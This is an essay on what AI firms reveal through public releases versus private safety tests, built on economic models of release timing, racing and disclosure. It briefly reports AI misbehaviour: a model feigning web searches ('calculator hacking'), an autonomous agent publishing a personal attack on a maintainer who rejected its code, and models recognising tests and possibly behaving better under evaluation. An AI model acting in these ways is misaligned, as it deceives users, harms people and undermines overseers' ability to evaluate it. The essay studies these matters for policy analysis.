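# What AI Firms Reveal by Releasing a System and Conceal by Testing in Private

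## What a release shows and what a private test keeps hidden

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large language models, AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Nobody, including the engineers who trained it, can predict how such a system will behave in every situation. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by testing the system in-house, or by letting the public use it and watching what happens. The choice affects how much the developer learns and who else learns, because users, competitors, journalists and regulators can all see something of a released product, while the results of in-house tests stay private unless the firm shares them.

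Rivals watch each other's launches, so the difference between public releases and private tests could affect what firms do. A firm that holds back its own system can learn from a competitor's release without revealing anything about its own. It could also withhold a test result, whether worrying or reassuring, for commercial reasons.

### Release, internal deployment and private testing

A release makes an AI system available to users outside the firm, through an app, a subscription or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software call the model). In a limited release, the firm chooses those users. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos 5, which went first to selected partners under a programme named Project Glasswing, while the public got Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that the next pair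 shares one underlying model, with classifiers (automatic filters) added to the Fable version. Anyone who tests Fable is therefore also testing the filters, and can learn about the underlying model only from what they let through.

Internal deployment is harder to define. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available "for access and usage exclusively within the developing organization". The system does real work, such as writing the firm's code or running its experiments, but no outsider can use it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to the word "exclusively". A firm may sell a model to the public and also use it to train the next one, and they want that model to count as internally deployed because of the sensitive work it does. Their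 broader definition makes sense if the worry is what a model might do inside the firm, but the narrower one is a better fit for the question of who learns what, since anyone can probe a model on public sale even if the firm also uses it internally.

Most released systems first go through an internal stage. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) says that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside the firm before release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some models may never be released.

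Private tests are safety tests whose results only the firm and anyone it chooses to tell can see. Staff may try to provoke dangerous answers, run standard question sets, or let a small group try the system before launch. The developer usually publishes selected results in a system card, a document that also describes the model's safeguards. The card normally comes out with the release, though Anthropic published one in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not put on general sale.

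### How outsiders learn from a release

According to Kwon and Casper, a release makes a system visible through its arrival on the market, user reports, researchers' analysis, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors. They argue that internal deployment produces none of these signals, and that information gets out only when the firm chooses to share it.

Ordinary use generates by far the most evidence, but most of it goes to the developer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after its public release. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator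 while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but counted 35.2 after release, about 21 times as many. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between their simulation and the live product.

OpenAI learned something from the release that its private method had missed. Its users learned much less, because at that rate a user would meet the behaviour about once in 2,800 replies and could not tell a one-off glitch from a pattern. A release also creates new private information, since only the developer holds the full logs. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of older conversations, the forecasts were still informative but were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

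Rivals probe more systematically than users do. Some of this probing came to light in August 2025, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of contract. According to Wired's reporting, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing, and prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* quotes OpenAI's communications chief calling such testing "industry standard". Anthropic evidently agreed in part, because it said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Anthropic researchers have also helped test rivals' models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) put models from six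 developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, through simulated situations in which an AI agent might do harm.

Independent evaluators should see more of a system than a competitor does, but often they don't. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), their access depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to "black-box" use, in which the evaluator sends questions and reads the answers without seeing the model's inner workings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research in which this kind of testing missed risks. Safeguards also interfere with testing. When Vals AI, which runs independent benchmarks, tested Claude Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions, it produced two scores, neither of which cleanly measures the underlying model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.18% when an older Anthropic model answered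 the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

Developers give some outsiders more access. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their filters, then closed the loopholes the testers found. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the heads of both companies said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their firms, and that a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton responded with a list of conditions. What governments learn from such testing may not reach the public or rival firms. The American testing centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is also not clearly independent of politics. Its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office,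 according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Public incidents reach people who were not looking for them. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which the maintainer of a volunteer project rejected a code contribution from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer. Anyone could read the attack, including rival developers. But a public incident shows only that such behavior can happen, not how often it does.

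Lawsuits are slow, and they need someone with a grievance and the money or lawyers to pursue it. But they can uncover material that probing the system cannot, because a court can order a firm to hand over internal test results and correspondence. The public may still not see this material if the court seals it or the parties settle first.

### Safety news and capability news

Outsiders may learn about a system's safety, meaning how likely it is to cause harm, or its capability, meaning what it can do. A competitor may respond to the two in opposite ways. A firm that learns a rival's model misbehaves might check its own, whereas news of a large advance in capability might prompt it to hurry.

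Unfortunately, a single test often produces both safety information and information useful to competitors. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported a safety finding, a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what the developer intended). The card also describes a test of whether a version of the model without its usual refusals could run an influence campaign. The score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, although the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. A regulator would read that score as a warning, but a competitor could also use it to judge how persuasive Anthropic's models have become.

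Charnock and colleagues see the same difficulty in disclosures about internal deployment. If a firm revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to in-house work, outsiders could better judge how fast AI was automating AI research, but there is a risk that competitors "may feel compelled to accelerate" in response. They propose publishing summaries and giving the details to auditors and regulators in confidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have raised a related objection to outside reviews, seeking significant control over what evaluators can publish because they say findings could expose trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The concern may well be sincere, but a firm could also use it to justify withholding a bad safety result, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is at work.

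### What a clean test does to the firm's estimate

A small calculation shows how far apart a firm and an outsider can end up. Suppose that before any testing everyone puts the chance that a new system is unsafe at 30%. The firm runs a private test that catches 60% of unsafe systems and never condemns a safe one. (The numbers are illustrative. The test has the form that Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, use in their economic model of release timing.)

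Imagine 1,000 such systems. Of the 300 unsafe ones, the test catches 180 and misses 120. All 700 safe ones pass. That leaves 820 systems with a clean result, of which 120 are unsafe, or 14.6%. In symbols, with λ for the prior chance that the system is unsafe and β for the precision of the test, the firm's estimate after a clean result is

λ(1 − β) / [(1 − λ) + λ(1 − β)] = 0.12 / 0.82 ≈ 14.6%.

An outsider who does not know of the test still puts the chance that the system is unsafe at 30%. That estimate is reasonable, because the firm had an 82% chance of ending up at 14.6% and an 18% chance of ending up certain that its system was unsafe, and these average out to 30%. But the outsider can't tell a firm with a clean result from one with a damning result.

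A competitor's release can also change a waiting firm's estimate of its own system's risk. Choi and colleagues assume that a release reveals whether the released system is safe, and that the safety of the two firms' systems is correlated because developers build them in similar ways. They write the correlation as ρ, where 0 means the risks are independent and 1 means the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. With ρ = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the waiting firm's estimated probability that its own system is unsafe falls from 14.6% to 6.6% if the competitor's system turns out safe. If the competitor's system turns out unsafe, the estimate rises to 42.6%, higher than before the waiting firm ran any test. The competitor learns nothing about the waiting firm's system from that firm's private test.

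### How little a quiet release proves

Real releases show much less than that. If a system causes harm with probability p on each use, independently, the chance of seeing no harm in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n harmless uses, we can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations without complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Zero complications in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

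A private test can miss failures that appear after release because it covers far fewer queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas models in public use handle billions a day. A thousand answers without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean three million failures in a billion queries. A developer can learn more from a small test by estimating how close each query comes to producing a bad answer, even when it produces none, and extrapolating from the worst queries. Jones and colleagues use this method to forecast up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but the gap between a thousand queries and a billion is six orders of magnitude.

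A release produces many more uses to observe than a private test does. If a million uses cause no harm, we can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about three in a million. That is low enough for a chatbot that occasionally gives bad cooking advice, but not very reassuring for a system that might help someone make a weapon.

The rule also assumes that somebody would notice every harm. Williams and colleagues worked with about 700,000 sampled conversations, for which 3/n is about 0.0004%. But they were prepared to rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour with a rate above about 0.003%, nearly seven times higher, chiefly because they assumed their audit would recognise a new pattern only after it had appeared at least ten times. Public reporting is surely much less complete than a deliberate audit. *Missing data as data* points out that an absence of burglary reports from 99% of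 a city's population is decent evidence that burglary is rare, while an absence of reports from 10% is weak evidence. If users reported one harm in every hundred, a million uses without a reported harm would count as only 10,000, and the upper limit on the rate of harm would rise from three in a million to three in ten thousand.

Delayed harms cause a similar problem. A security hole that a model wrote into a company's software last month may not be discovered for a year, so last month's uses cannot yet count as harmless. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers of drug trials to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The assumption of independence also fails when attackers find a prompt that defeats the safeguards and share it.

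None of this is a reason to keep a system in the lab, where the sample is even smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real-world use. Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from every type of conventional test, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

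### Three claims

The asymmetry comes down to three claims: release informs rivals, private tests do not, and firms act on the difference.

Rivals almost certainly learn from a release what a system can do and which failures careful probing can provoke. It is much less clear that they learn about rare harms, because only the releasing firm can measure how often those occur. Rivals don't learn what a private test found unless someone decides to disclose it, whether the firm in a system card, an evaluator with permission to publish, a government tester, or an employee.

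Whether firms act on the difference is the hardest to establish, because a late release has many possible causes. The product may be unfinished, or the firm may be short of computing power. Delaney and Acharya suggest another motive unrelated to learning about safety, which is that a firm with a model good enough to speed up research would rather not sell it to competitors. There is one piece of direct evidence, from the dispute over Claude. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* reproduces a passage in which Wired's sources said that comparisons with Claude helped OpenAI see how its own models behaved under similar conditions and make adjustments. In this case, a firm changed its product because of what it learned from a rival's release. Supporting the stronger claim would require an example of a firm that changed a release date or withheld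 a test result for the same reason.

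## Models of when to release

An economic model can show when a firm would benefit from delaying a release and when it would do better to rush, but not whether any firm has delayed in order to learn from a rival's release. Choi and colleagues, whose private test appeared in the calculation above, built a model in which either can happen. Firms may rush because the first to release keeps more customers, or wait because watching a rival's release costs nothing. Racing is the more familiar story about AI, but economists have studied this kind of waiting since the 1990s.

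### Learning from somebody else's experiment

Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, considered players who each choose between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky option of unknown quality. Players learn from each other's experiments, so information is a public good, and each player would rather let others do the experimenting. Bolton and Harris also found an opposing effect, which they called the encouragement effect. A player may experiment more today if the results could lead others to experiment sooner, since everyone will learn from those later experiments.

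Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, worked out a simpler version. One of their examples is a group of oil companies deciding whether to explore a new site, which is either rich or barren. The first discovery by anyone settles the question, and until then everyone grows steadily more pessimistic. If N firms cooperate, they should stop exploring when the probability that the site is rich falls to

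p* = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs],

where s is the payoff from an existing site, g is the average payoff from a rich new one, and μ is the firms' discount rate divided by the rate of discoveries at a rich site. With s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1, a firm on its own stops at one third, while two cooperating firms carry on down to one quarter, because a discovery benefits both. But two competing firms that follow the same strategy also stop at one third. If they start out believing that the site has a 30% chance of being rich, neither explores it, although both would gain on average if they explored together.

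The important news in AI safety is usually bad news. Keller and Rady (2015) adapted the model to "breakdowns", damaging failures that are more frequent when the risky option is poor. In their example, Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries caused fires on Boeing's 787. Airbus learned about a shared technology from its rival's accidents, without having any of its own.

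Adding competitors doesn't necessarily speed up release. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, studied investors who each have private information and reveal it by investing, so each has a reason to let others go first. In their model, beyond a certain number of investors, adding more only increases the number who delay.

However, *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) showed that players can avoid free-riding and sustain the best level of experimentation if everyone stops as soon as one of them shirks, since a shirker then has nobody left to learn from. This threat works when news arrives in small pieces, but fails when a single success settles the question, because everyone then wants the risky option and nobody would carry out the punishment. The paper also mentions a laboratory experiment in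 which people took turns experimenting instead of cooperating in this way.

In most of these models, a player who waits loses only time. An AI firm that waits may also lose customers to a rival, but it can test its own system in the meantime. Choi and colleagues include both possibilities in their model.

### One firm deciding alone

They begin with a single firm and two periods. A safe system earns the firm a profit of 1 in each period. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe as soon as the firm releases it. The firm then pays a liability L, withdraws the system and earns nothing more. As before, λ is the prior risk, and δ is the weight the firm puts on the second period relative to the first. If it releases at once, its expected payoff is

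(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL.

If it waits, it runs the private test described earlier, with precision β, and releases in the second period only if the test finds nothing. That is worth

δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L],

or zero if this is negative, since the firm can always drop the project.

Suppose that λ = 0.62, β = 0.75, and L and δ both equal 1. Releasing at once is worth 0.14 and waiting is worth 0.225, so the firm waits. A release that lasted only one period would lose money on average (0.38 − 0.62 = −0.24). Releasing at once has a positive value only because the release is partly an experiment. The firm finds out whether the system is safe, and goes on selling it if so.

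A weak enough test makes no difference to the firm. If β is below δ/(1 + δ), which is one half when the two periods count equally, the firm either releases immediately or never releases, because the test provides too little information to justify giving up a period of sales.

### Adding a rival

In a model with two identical firms, each chooses between releasing early and waiting. Once both have systems on the market, they share profits and liabilities equally if they released at the same time. If one released first, it keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half. Choi and colleagues suggest several reasons for this advantage: user data improves the product, a good in-house model helps a firm build the next one, and customers find it troublesome to switch.

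As before, a release settles for both firms whether the released system is safe, while a test result stays with the firm that ran the test. The simplest case is a risk correlation ρ of 1, where the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. With L and δ equal to 1, the payoffs to one firm are then:

- both release early: [2(1 − λ) − λ]/2
- it releases early and the rival waits: (1 − λ)(1 + k) − λ
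- it waits and the rival releases early: (1 − λ)(1 − k)
- both wait: [(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β²)]/2

A firm that expects its rival to wait compares releasing alone with both firms waiting. If it would gain more by releasing alone, it has an incentive to pre-empt its rival. A firm that expects its rival to release chooses between releasing too and watching. If it would gain more by releasing, Choi and colleagues attribute its decision to fear of missing out. If it would gain more by watching, it free-rides on the rival's release.

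The table applies these formulas to two cases with k = 0.7. The cases differ in the quality of the test and, slightly, in the prior risk. The bottom row is part of a calculation explained later.

| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Prior risk λ | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Test precision β | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Each firm's payoff if both release early | 0.070 | 0.190 |
| Payoff from releasing alone | 0.026 | 0.242 |
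| Payoff from waiting while the rival releases | 0.114 | 0.138 |
| Each firm's payoff if both wait | 0.054 | 0.204 |
| Joint profit if both release early | 0.140 | 0.380 |
| Joint profit if both wait | 0.109 | 0.407 |
| Each firm's payoff if both wait and pool their results | 0.171 | 0.229 |

### With a weak test, both firms wait

With the weak test, a firm earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does (0.054 rather than 0.026 if the rival waits, and 0.114 rather than 0.070 if the rival releases early). So both firms wait and earn 0.109 together, though they would earn 0.140 if both released early. This is insufficient entry, judged by the firms' joint profit.

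The two firms would also have made a combined 0.140 if only one of them had released, because with identical risks both firms learn everything from one experiment. But the firm that released would have made 0.026 and the firm that watched would have made 0.114, more than four times as much, so neither wants to go first.

Two firms with a 75% test jointly prefer to release early, while a single firm with the same test prefers to wait, largely because the two firms don't see each other's results. If the systems are unsafe, a single firm's test misses the problem 25% of the time. With two separate tests, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%, and one miss is enough for an unsafe system to reach the public. One firm could find the flaw and quietly shelve its product while the other releases a system with the same flaw. Waiting is worth 0.225 to the single firm but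 only 0.109 to the two firms combined.

### With a strong test, both firms rush

With the strong test, a firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does. It earns 0.242 rather than 0.204 if the rival waits, and 0.190 rather than 0.138 if the rival releases early. The result is a race to the bottom with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms release early and earn 0.190 each, although each would have earned 0.204 if both had waited.

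The race costs the firms only about 7% of their profits, but it harms the public much more. When both firms release early, they skip an excellent test, and the chance of a catastrophe stays at the prior risk of 54%. If both waited and tested, it would be 0.54 × (1 − 0.95²), or about 5%.

A race can also start when neither firm wants to pre-empt the other. Suppose the prior risk in the strong-test case rises to 57% and nothing else changes. If both firms wait, each earns 0.187, and a firm that released alone would earn only 0.161. If both release, each earns 0.145, and a firm that waited alone would earn only 0.129. Neither firm gains by switching alone in either case, so what each does depends on what it expects its rival to do. Choi and colleagues call the worse outcome, in which both release, a "FOMO-driven race to the bottom". A believable promise to wait would be enough to prevent the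 race at 57%, but not at 54%, where a firm would release even if it trusted its rival to wait.

### What if waiting firms shared their test results?

Choi and colleagues keep test results private throughout. The calculation in this part is not in their paper, but it needs only a small change to their formulas. Suppose that firms which wait tell each other what their tests found, and both drop their systems if either test raises an alarm. An unsafe system then gets out only if both tests miss it, which happens with probability (1 − β)². Each firm's payoff from waiting becomes

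δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)²L]/2.

In the weak-test case this rises from 0.054 to 0.171. Waiting is now the best choice for the firms jointly as well as separately, since it yields 0.341 in total, compared with 0.140 from releasing early. The firms act as before but with much better information, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 27% to about 4%.

In the strong-test case, the payoff from waiting rises only from 0.204 to 0.229, still less than the 0.242 a firm can get by releasing alone, so the race continues. Even a perfect test would raise the payoff from waiting to only 0.230. No amount of safety information stops these firms from racing, because they are competing for market share. Pooling does make a small difference. A firm wants to pre-empt its rival whenever k is above about 0.62 without pooling, and above about 0.67 with it.

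Pooling also doesn't help a firm whose rival has already decided to release, since the first firm will learn the truth from its rival's release. So in the example with a prior risk of 57%, both firms could still rush, even though waiting together becomes more attractive.

The benefit of pooling depends on the two tests making independent mistakes, which Choi and colleagues also assume when calculating the payoff if both firms wait. Firms that use similar question sets and methods may well miss the same flaws. In the extreme case, where one test misses a flaw exactly when the other does, pooling gains nothing. The weak-test case then has no insufficient entry to fix either, because two waiting firms would make 0.225 together even with private results, which is more than 0.140. One would therefore want to know how often the firms' tests miss the same flaws before concluding that firms are waiting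 too long or should share results.

Another difficulty is that a firm whose tests found no flaw could claim to have found one, scare its rival out and have the market to itself. Firms would therefore have to share evidence that their rivals can check.

### Systems that are only partly alike

Real systems are related but not identical, and Choi and colleagues solve this general case with L and δ still equal to 1. They consider only prior risks above one half, because below that a release is profitable even in a single period and firms have no joint reason to wait. For a given first-mover advantage, a race to the bottom can arise when the prior risk is just above one half, and insufficient entry can arise when it is higher. Above about 73%, no firm releases early, which is also best for joint profit. With k = 0.7, the switch from the race to insufficient entry comes at about 58%. A larger first-mover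 advantage raises that point, but never beyond two thirds.

Correlation between the firms' systems makes both problems worse in most cases. When the systems are alike, a firm with a safe system will probably face a rival whose system is also safe, so releasing first is worth more. The firm can also learn more by letting its rival go first. Improving the tests does not always reduce the two problems, because in most of the cases examined, both are worst when the test is neither very good nor very bad.

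A rival's outcome matters to a firm only if it could change the firm's decision. With L = 1, a firm should release in the second period whenever it thinks its system is more likely safe than not. In the earlier example, with a prior risk of 30%, a firm with a clean test raised its estimate of its own risk from 14.6% to 42.6% after its competitor's system turned out to be unsafe. The estimate was still below 50%, so the firm would release anyway. When a firm's own test is informative enough that the rival's result wouldn't change its decision, it gains nothing by waiting for that result, and the rival's early release makes it keener to release early too.

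A firm might also wait for a reason unrelated to learning. Even with ρ = 0, it might stay out because its rival's system will probably fail, leaving the whole market free in the second period. To an outsider this would look the same as free-riding on information, so letting a rival go first doesn't show that a firm wanted to learn from it.

### What is best for everyone else

Joint profit leaves out customers and victims. To bring them in, Choi and colleagues add the benefit C that consumers get from a safe system in each period and the total harm D that an unsafe one does to society. For a single firm, they find that private and social incentives match when

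L = D/(1 + C).

If consumers gain twice what the firm earns (C = 2), the firm should be liable for one third of the harm. It collects only a third of the benefit, so paying for all the harm would make it too cautious.

With two firms, society does best if both release early or both wait. If the harm is large enough and the two periods count about equally, both should wait, and any race to the bottom that hurts the firms also hurts society. However, insufficient entry can hurt the firms without hurting society. In the weak-test case, the model's formulas imply that society is better off waiting once D exceeds about 1.09 × (1 + C), where 1 + C is the benefit of one period of a safe system. Firms that hold back to free-ride on each other's experiments could then benefit the public. I would therefore be wary of policies that encourage earlier release on the grounds that free-riding is inefficient.

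Choi and colleagues recommend first setting liability correctly, then addressing the race, which correct liability doesn't eliminate. They suggest weakening the first-mover advantage by supporting open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), and reducing correlation by giving academic researchers computing power and data to try different approaches. Because governments have limited control over either, Choi and colleagues think that direct regulation based on risk assessment, such as the EU AI Act, may be warranted, and that avoiding a global race may require cooperation between the United States and China. They also point to Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who propose separate rules for experimentation and public release.

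The suggestion about open-weight models does not fit well with the rest of the analysis. In Choi and colleagues' theoretical model, a firm withdraws an unsafe system after one period, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. If many firms build on the same open model, their risks also become more correlated, which makes a race more likely according to Choi and colleagues' results.

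### How much depends on the assumptions

In both worked cases the system is more likely than not to be unsafe, which seems unrealistic for a product about to go on sale. The risks are this high because the examples set L = 1, so a catastrophe costs the firm no more than one period's profit. If the liability were nine times the profit, the strong-test race would occur at prior risks between about 11% and 13.5%, and the weak-test insufficient entry between about 14.6% and 16.5%. These risks are more believable, but the ranges are narrow. When the two systems share the same risk, competition changes the timing of release only within such a range. Outside it, the firms do what is best for their joint profit anyway. The model therefore shows that both problems can happen, but it doesn't show that either is common.

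The assumption that a release reveals everything is the least realistic, because an uneventful release proves little and only the releasing firm sees much of the usage data. If rivals learn less than the releasing firm, they gain less from free-riding, and releasing early looks relatively better.

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, study the opposite extreme, where each player sees what the other does but not the result. They find that players experiment at least as much as they would if results were public. When players don't randomise their choices, the total amount of experimentation is never much below the social optimum and can reach twice that level. A player who keeps going appears to have had a success, which encourages the other to continue. In this model, players experiment to learn whether an option is profitable,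 and third parties aren't harmed, so the result doesn't carry over directly to safety. But AI firms could easily take a rival's continued sales as evidence that its system is safe, when the rival just hasn't found the problem yet.

Choi and colleagues note in a footnote that if a release can't be undone, the information from an early release is worthless because the firm can't act on it. Suppose that in the strong-test case an unsafe system stays in use and the firm pays the liability in both periods. Releasing alone would then be worth −0.298 instead of 0.242, and the race would disappear. But this holds only if the firm actually pays. A firm that goes bankrupt after the first catastrophe has no reason to care about the second, and its rivals might release early for the same reason. Choi and colleagues also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, who found that whether society should delay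 adopting AI depends on how people learn about its harms and whether those harms can be reversed.

Treating the firms as identical also leaves out differences in how much they have to lose, which probably matter. A catastrophe would cost a firm with a large business more than a start-up that is running out of money. The start-up might therefore release first while the established firm watches, even if their systems and tests were equally good. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some firms, such as Anthropic, take safety more seriously than others, but they also cite a former employee who described constant pressure there to set aside what matters most.

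They check what happens if competition lowers prices, so that two firms together earn less than one would. A small price effect widens the range of cases in which firms race because pre-empting a rival is profitable, but it has a mixed effect on insufficient entry.

Finally, firms in the model can discover that a system is unsafe but can't spend money to make it safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend more on speed, and the risk of disaster if one of them succeeds goes up. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected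 value.

Choi and colleagues' model does not cover a catastrophe bad enough to hurt everyone, because it assumes that a firm that stays out of the market loses nothing when its rival causes one. Staying out offers no protection from such a catastrophe. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that in that case firms may as well take part and hope to win. That makes racing more attractive than it is in the model's worked cases, and waiting for a rival's experiment less attractive, since the waiting firm might not survive the result.

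Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to go slower, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. But the commitment has to be credible, and a firm that does all its safety work in private would find it hard to prove that it was keeping its word.

### Releasing to some users first

In the models discussed so far, a firm must release a system to everyone or to no one. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines a third option, in which a developer gives an AI system to some users before others. The paper focuses on cybersecurity, where the same system can help defenders repair software and attackers break into it.

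Defenders have more to do than attackers. They must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it, which in Landolt and colleagues' model takes about nine weeks. An attacker only has to find the flaw, or take apart the patch to see what it repairs, and write code to exploit it. So giving both sides a better AI system doesn't help defenders much. When Landolt and colleagues moved both sides from GPT-4o to the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and defenders ended up hardly better off.

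In the simulations, giving defenders a head start with Mythos Preview while attackers still used the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with releasing it to everyone at once. When there were two flaws to fix, the best head start was 24 weeks. For each of the four successive model upgrades studied, a head start of some length beat both immediate release and no release in 80% to 95% of simulations with varied assumptions about what the models can do.

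The case for some head start is stronger than the case for 168 days. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate from published test results how quickly each model finds and fixes flaws, rather than measuring it. They also had no data on what a delay costs the developer, so they picked a value from the range in which a limited head start is best. Mozilla's experience offers some support for a head start. They report that Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

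Under staged access, the developer and its partners see how the model performs in real work, but rival developers see much less than they would after a public launch. In Choi and colleagues' terms, the developer gets some of the information a release would provide while giving rivals less to free-ride on.

Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work, but it could undo the benefit of restricted access. If a rival publicly released an equally capable model after two months, attackers would catch up at once. The remaining 100 or so days of restricted access would then protect nobody, and the cautious developer would lose customers. A developer that expects this has less reason to offer a long head start.

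## Models of whether to publish test results

Choi and colleagues assume that firms keep their test results private, but a firm with a clean result has a reason to publish it. In the earlier example, a clean private test lowered the firm's estimate that its system was unsafe from 30% to 14.6%, while outsiders stayed at 30%. Buyers would presumably pay more if they saw the result, and a regulator might worry less. If firms with good results usually publish them, outsiders can learn something from a firm that publishes nothing. Since around 1980, economists have studied how much they can learn, mostly for ordinary consumer products.

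### Signals and evidence

A firm can signal to buyers that its product is safe by doing something that would be too expensive for a firm with an unsafe product to imitate. Suppose a firm promises to pay 100 to each customer its system harms. This promise costs an average of 5 per customer if the system harms 5% of them, and 40 if it harms 40%. If buyers will pay 20 extra for a system with this guarantee, only the firm with the safer system gains by offering it, so buyers can infer safety from the guarantee without seeing any test results.

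Price can work similarly. Daughety and Reinganum analyse a firm that can either pay to disclose how safe its product is or let buyers infer this from the price. When a safer product costs more in production and liability combined, a firm that has one charges more than it otherwise would. The firm sometimes relies on the price even when disclosure would be more efficient.

Verifiable disclosure means publishing evidence that others can check, so that a firm can withhold its results but not misstate them. Without the check, a published score would be worthless, because a firm with an unsafe system could publish the same score. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) suggests that a firm could have a reputable independent body confirm its results.

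AI developers can't fully rely on either guarantees or system cards. A guarantee is convincing only if the firm could afford to pay, so one from a start-up close to bankruptcy is not. Outsiders can verify only part of a system card. They can rerun a standard question set on a model that is on sale, but they usually can't repeat a test on a version without safeguards or on a model that the firm uses only internally.

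### Why silence should give way to disclosure

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, argue that firms will disclose the quality of their products even if no law requires it. Suppose that safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that every firm knows its own score and can publish it for free in a form buyers can check, and that buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect.

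If no firm published, buyers would pay 50 for every system. Every firm scoring above 50 would then gain by publishing, since a firm with a score of 80, for example, would receive 80. Buyers would realise that the remaining silent firms score below 50, and would pay them only 25. Firms between 25 and 50 would then gain by publishing, which would lower the price for silent firms to 12.5, and so on. Whenever the silent firms are those scoring below some level t, buyers pay them t/2, so a firm just below t does better by publishing. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until t reaches zero.

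If unravelling worked perfectly for AI, compulsory disclosure would add nothing, and anyone could treat a missing test result as a terrible one. But unravelling depends on an audience that rewards safety. A company choosing a coding assistant will care whether it deletes files, but may not pay more for a system that is less useful to a stranger who wants to make a weapon. If so, developers earn little by publishing good results about such dangers, and outsiders can infer little from their silence. A regulator could supply the missing incentive by restricting systems whose developers publish nothing.

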